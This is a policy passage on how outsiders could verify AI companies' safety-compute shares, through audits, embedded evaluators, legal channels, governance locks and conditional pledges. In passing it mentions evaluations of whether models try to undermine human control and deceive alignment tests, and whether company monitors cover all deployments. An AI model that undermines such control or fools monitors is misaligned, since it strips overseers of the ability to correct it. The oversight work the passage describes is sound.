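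Actions that require a company to give something up are more convincing than announcements, but the company can reverse them too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the voluntary steps that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in November. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability leads. These moves immediately reduce Anthropic's capacity for capability research, so they are good evidence of what the company is doing now. They are weaker evidence of what it will do next year, because Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

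### Verified compute allocation disclosures

One way to let outsiders check a safety share is a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular public report that an outside auditor checks. Dean and Larsen would have companies produce it in five steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips.
2. **Classification.** It sorts the jobs by purpose and adds up the compute used for each.
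3. **Publication.** Every two weeks or so, it publishes the breakdown, its method and an estimated error rate. It also lists possible mistakes and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. **Sampling.** The report describes about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects.
5. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the report.

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using other compute it can't see. To check the visible compute, the auditor could pick jobs from the log, read their code and ask the people who ran them what they were for. To check for hidden compute, the auditor needs an independent count of the chips, perhaps from purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the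 logged jobs and the estimated idle time add up to only 300 million, the company has to explain the other 36 million.

Random sampling is much more likely to catch a mislabelled project when the company repeats it. A project that uses a fiftieth of the non-capability compute has about a 45 percent chance of appearing in any one report, but about a 97 percent chance of appearing in at least one of six. A project a twentieth of that size would have about a 54 percent chance of appearing within a year. Sampling only helps if the description shows what the project really does, so the auditor should compare each description with the job's code.

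Dean and Larsen expect an error of up to about 6 percent even with the stronger auditing they propose. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, a reported safety share of 25 percent could actually be anywhere from 19 to 31 percent, which is still informative, but a reported share of 4 percent could be almost zero. These audits can therefore verify a large safety commitment much better than a small one, unless the auditor examines the safety jobs more closely than the rest.

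Dean and Larsen fear that executives could deceive the auditor, or that staff could hide work from their own leaders. Generous project labels and the use of contractors' chips could also distort the figures, even if nobody lies. Dean and Larsen would make companies state explicitly that they are not doing these things. They expect a chief executive who has to make that statement to order internal checks first, which seems plausible if a false statement has legal consequences.

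The same records would help enforce a waiting period before a company uses a new model for capability research. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs ran that model, and that the company wasn't getting the same help through a publicly released model.

### Evaluators inside the company

An audit of chip-hours doesn't show whether safety staff have access to the newest model or whether managers listen to them, but someone working inside the company might find out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. An outside group that tests only the finished model can't check those procedures.

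In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that they would be able to publish their findings without the company's editorial control. A month later, six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR had begun work there. Anthropic gave them equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

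METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much that power matters. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

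METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what the missing evidence means.

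The assessment still revealed something Anthropic's own publication had not. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use that July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company could round a safety share in its own favour just as easily, and outsiders wouldn't know unless someone had read the private figures.

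In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the company and the evaluators for themselves. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. A safety share is an exception because it is a number with a definition, so it is a good thing for evaluators to check early. However, the November assessment was about the speed of research and did not audit the 6 percent that Anthropic had reported for safety.

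OpenAI chose four outside groups, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Their assignments are narrower.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then a test of its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
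| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the compute. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of Transluce's findings goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

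Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly as essential. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

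Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

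These restrictions matter a lot for a safety allocation, because a researcher who has stopped asking for chips is more likely to mention it in conversation than in a formal document. None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute, so the programme can't show whether OpenAI is keeping its 20 percent pledge.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company can't revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banks fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But METR has published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. Evaluators without legal powers can make a breach more visible, but someone else has to impose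 consequences for it.

### Which promises have legal force

A safety share set by company policy has the least protection, because the company can change the policy whenever it likes. Anthropic changed its own policy to drop its commitment to pause development, though it did so openly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such policies more binding. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require a safety share, but a developer that wrote one into its framework would have to comply with it or announce the change. SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report violations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million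 about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

Dean and Larsen would start with the SB 53 framework but want the figures to move to financial disclosures as soon as possible. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a securities filing, and US regulators can take action against the company and its executives. These legal risks suit a report of compute the company has already used. They work less well for a promise, because a company that sincerely planned to give safety 10 percent and later changed its mind may not have misled anyone. To create liability, a false figure also has to matter to investors, who might not care whether safety received 4 percent or 6.

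The European Union comes closest to regulating safety resources directly. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. One measure in the Code asks them to give the people who manage those risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute, but it doesn't define "appropriate" as a percentage. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion. But without a standard for comparison, a regulator would find it hard to prove that devoting 4 percent of compute to safety was inappropriate.

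The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. The companies that signed it pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that pledge no matter what share of its compute it devoted to safety.

None of these channels sets a minimum safety share. They differ in what happens to a developer that commits to a minimum share and then fails to meet it.

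| Where the developer puts its safety share | Strongest likely consequence of a breach | How the developer can change the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Bad publicity | Rewrite the policy at any time |
| SB 53 framework | State fine of up to $1 million per violation | Publish the change and the reasons for it |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits and penalties for materially false statements | Announce a new plan, but not falsify past figures |
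| Evidence of compliance with the EU Code | Fine under the AI Act if the developer fails in its wider duties | Argue that a different share is still appropriate |
| White House Accord | Bad publicity and political pressure | Withdraw |

Legislation could close some of these gaps, for example by making embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei wants. He also argues that companies that comply with such a law should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If a developer promised 10 percent of its effort to safety and gave only 3 percent, anyone who sued after an accident could then use the broken promise as evidence. That risk could also lead a cautious company's lawyers to advise against promising anything, which is an argument for requiring every large developer to disclose its share.

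Congress can also use its existing subpoena power to get the facts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows about the speed of its research. Congress could ask for compute records too. A subpoena might reveal a breach that has already happened, but it would be a poor replacement for regular audits because companies can't predict when a subpoena will come.

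### Locks inside the company

A company can also make its promise harder for managers to break, most simply by requiring a board committee to approve any cut to the safety share. If the committee is made up of directors who don't work for the company, they have less reason than managers to care about a late product launch. But the full board can usually change the committee's members or powers, and whoever elects the board can replace the directors.

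OpenAI's safety committee has more protection because it belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under the 2025 restructuring that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can stop the release of a model. That is a strong power, but it applies at the end of development, so a committee that has it may still have no say when a manager refuses a safety team's request for chips two years earlier.

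Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but it also lets stockholders remove the trust's powers if enough of them agree. The founders, who hold a special class of shares, are another group that can protect the safety allocation or help to cut it.

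A developer could instead write a minimum share into its charter, the legal document that sets out a company's powers and purpose. Changing a charter normally requires a vote of the board and then of the stockholders, so a research manager couldn't lower the share during a busy week. But if the founders hold most of the votes, they can approve the change themselves. The developer could therefore also require separate approval from an outside trust and 90 days' public notice. The notice would give employees, customers and regulators time to react even if everyone with a vote agreed to cut the share.

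Most people whom an AI disaster would harm can neither vote on such a change nor sue over it. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the public, but under Delaware law only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce it. A contract could give someone else the right to complain and a reason to do so. For example, a developer could promise a university or a safety foundation a fixed amount of compute and agree to pay it for every chip-hour not delivered.

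A developer shouldn't fix its safety share permanently, because the right share changes as models and methods change. It should be able to raise the share easily but lower it only through a slow process. If its safety teams can't use all their chips, it can lend out the unused ones while that process runs.

### Pledges that bind only when rivals join

Competition gives a developer a reason not to bind itself alone. A conditional pledge reduces this problem because it takes effect only if rivals make the same commitment. In the invented two-company race described earlier, each company expects $33 billion if neither limits its spending on speed. If both hold that spending to 10 percent, each expects $45 billion, but a company that does so alone expects only $27 billion. If a company makes a conditional pledge and its rival refuses to match it, both still expect $33 billion.

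The pledge needs verification as soon as it takes effect. If one company keeps its spending on speed at 10 percent while the other secretly raises its own to 23 percent, the cheating company expects $54 billion instead of $45 billion. Suppose, very roughly, that these gains build up evenly over the race and that the honest company returns to full speed when it finds out. The cheating company then comes out ahead only if it goes undetected for more than 57 percent of the race. Audited reports every two weeks would make that difficult.

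A conditional pledge can also let a developer look responsible without changing anything. It might offer to devote half its compute to safety once every rival agrees, knowing that one of them never will. The pledge is more credible if the developer specifies which rivals must act and what they must do, and if no single company can block it. A developer could devote 10 percent of its compute to safety now and promise 20 percent once companies with two-thirds of the world's frontier AI compute have made the same commitment. The first 10 percent shows that it will give up some compute for safety whatever its rivals do.

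The condition could be a level of danger instead of a rival's promise. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes defining which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. It says policy should encourage companies that pass a threshold to move resources from that research to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. A developer could combine the two conditions, but each one gives companies something more to argue about before they move any resources.

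Rivals that coordinate may also break antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A good motive is not always a defence. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Rivals can also use cooperation on safety to agree to do less safety work. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

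An agreement to spend at least 10 percent on safety is easier to defend legally than one to spend exactly 10 percent, because a fixed figure would stop companies from competing to be safer. A shared limit on capability research carries more legal risk because it would directly slow improvements to the products the companies sell. A developer can set and publish its own safety share without any agreement. The legal risk of publicly offering to match rivals' shares is less clear, since officials might see the offer as an invitation to form an agreement.

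Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The safest solution is a law that applies the same rule to everyone. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement, though its answer doesn't bind the courts in private lawsuits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could probably agree on a common definition of safety research with little legal risk, but it would need more care if it limited what its members build.

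### Confidential figures, cost and quality

Anthropic says it can't publicly share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, since a breakdown every two weeks could show rivals when a large training run had begun. But a developer can publish a percentage without the total, as Anthropic did with its 6 percent. Lifland considers outside verification essential and public disclosure desirable but less necessary. The auditor could therefore check the figures every two weeks while the public saw a quarterly average a month or two later.

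Confidentiality does the most damage when a conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence, as in METR's assessment. An auditor checking a safety share can publish the result, the definition and the likely error while keeping the log private. If the company redacts any of those three, readers should treat the share as unverified.

The cost of outside auditors is small for the largest developers. A team of 50 at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate. The company's engineers would also lose time, and every outsider with access adds some risk that a model or a secret will leak. The same requirements could be too much for a company with 30 employees, so a rule could exempt developers that use less than a certain amount of compute.

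An audit can confirm how much effort a developer devotes to safety, but not whether the research is good. A developer could truthfully report giving safety 25 percent of its compute while using that compute to repeat easy experiments. Financial audits have the same limit, since an accountant can confirm that a drug company spent $1 billion on research without knowing whether any of its drugs will work. Investors still want the accounts, because they can't judge whether the money was well spent without knowing how much was spent.

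Outside researchers would need to judge the research, rather than the auditor. Once a year, the auditor could give them twenty safety projects drawn at random. They would read the results and interview the teams, and could ask what the developer learned and whether it changed anything as a result, for example by delaying a release or replacing a monitor that had failed. The selection needs to be random because a company that chose its own examples would choose its best. The reviewers should expect many projects to fail. If all twenty succeeded, they might reasonably suspect that the safety teams were avoiding difficult questions.
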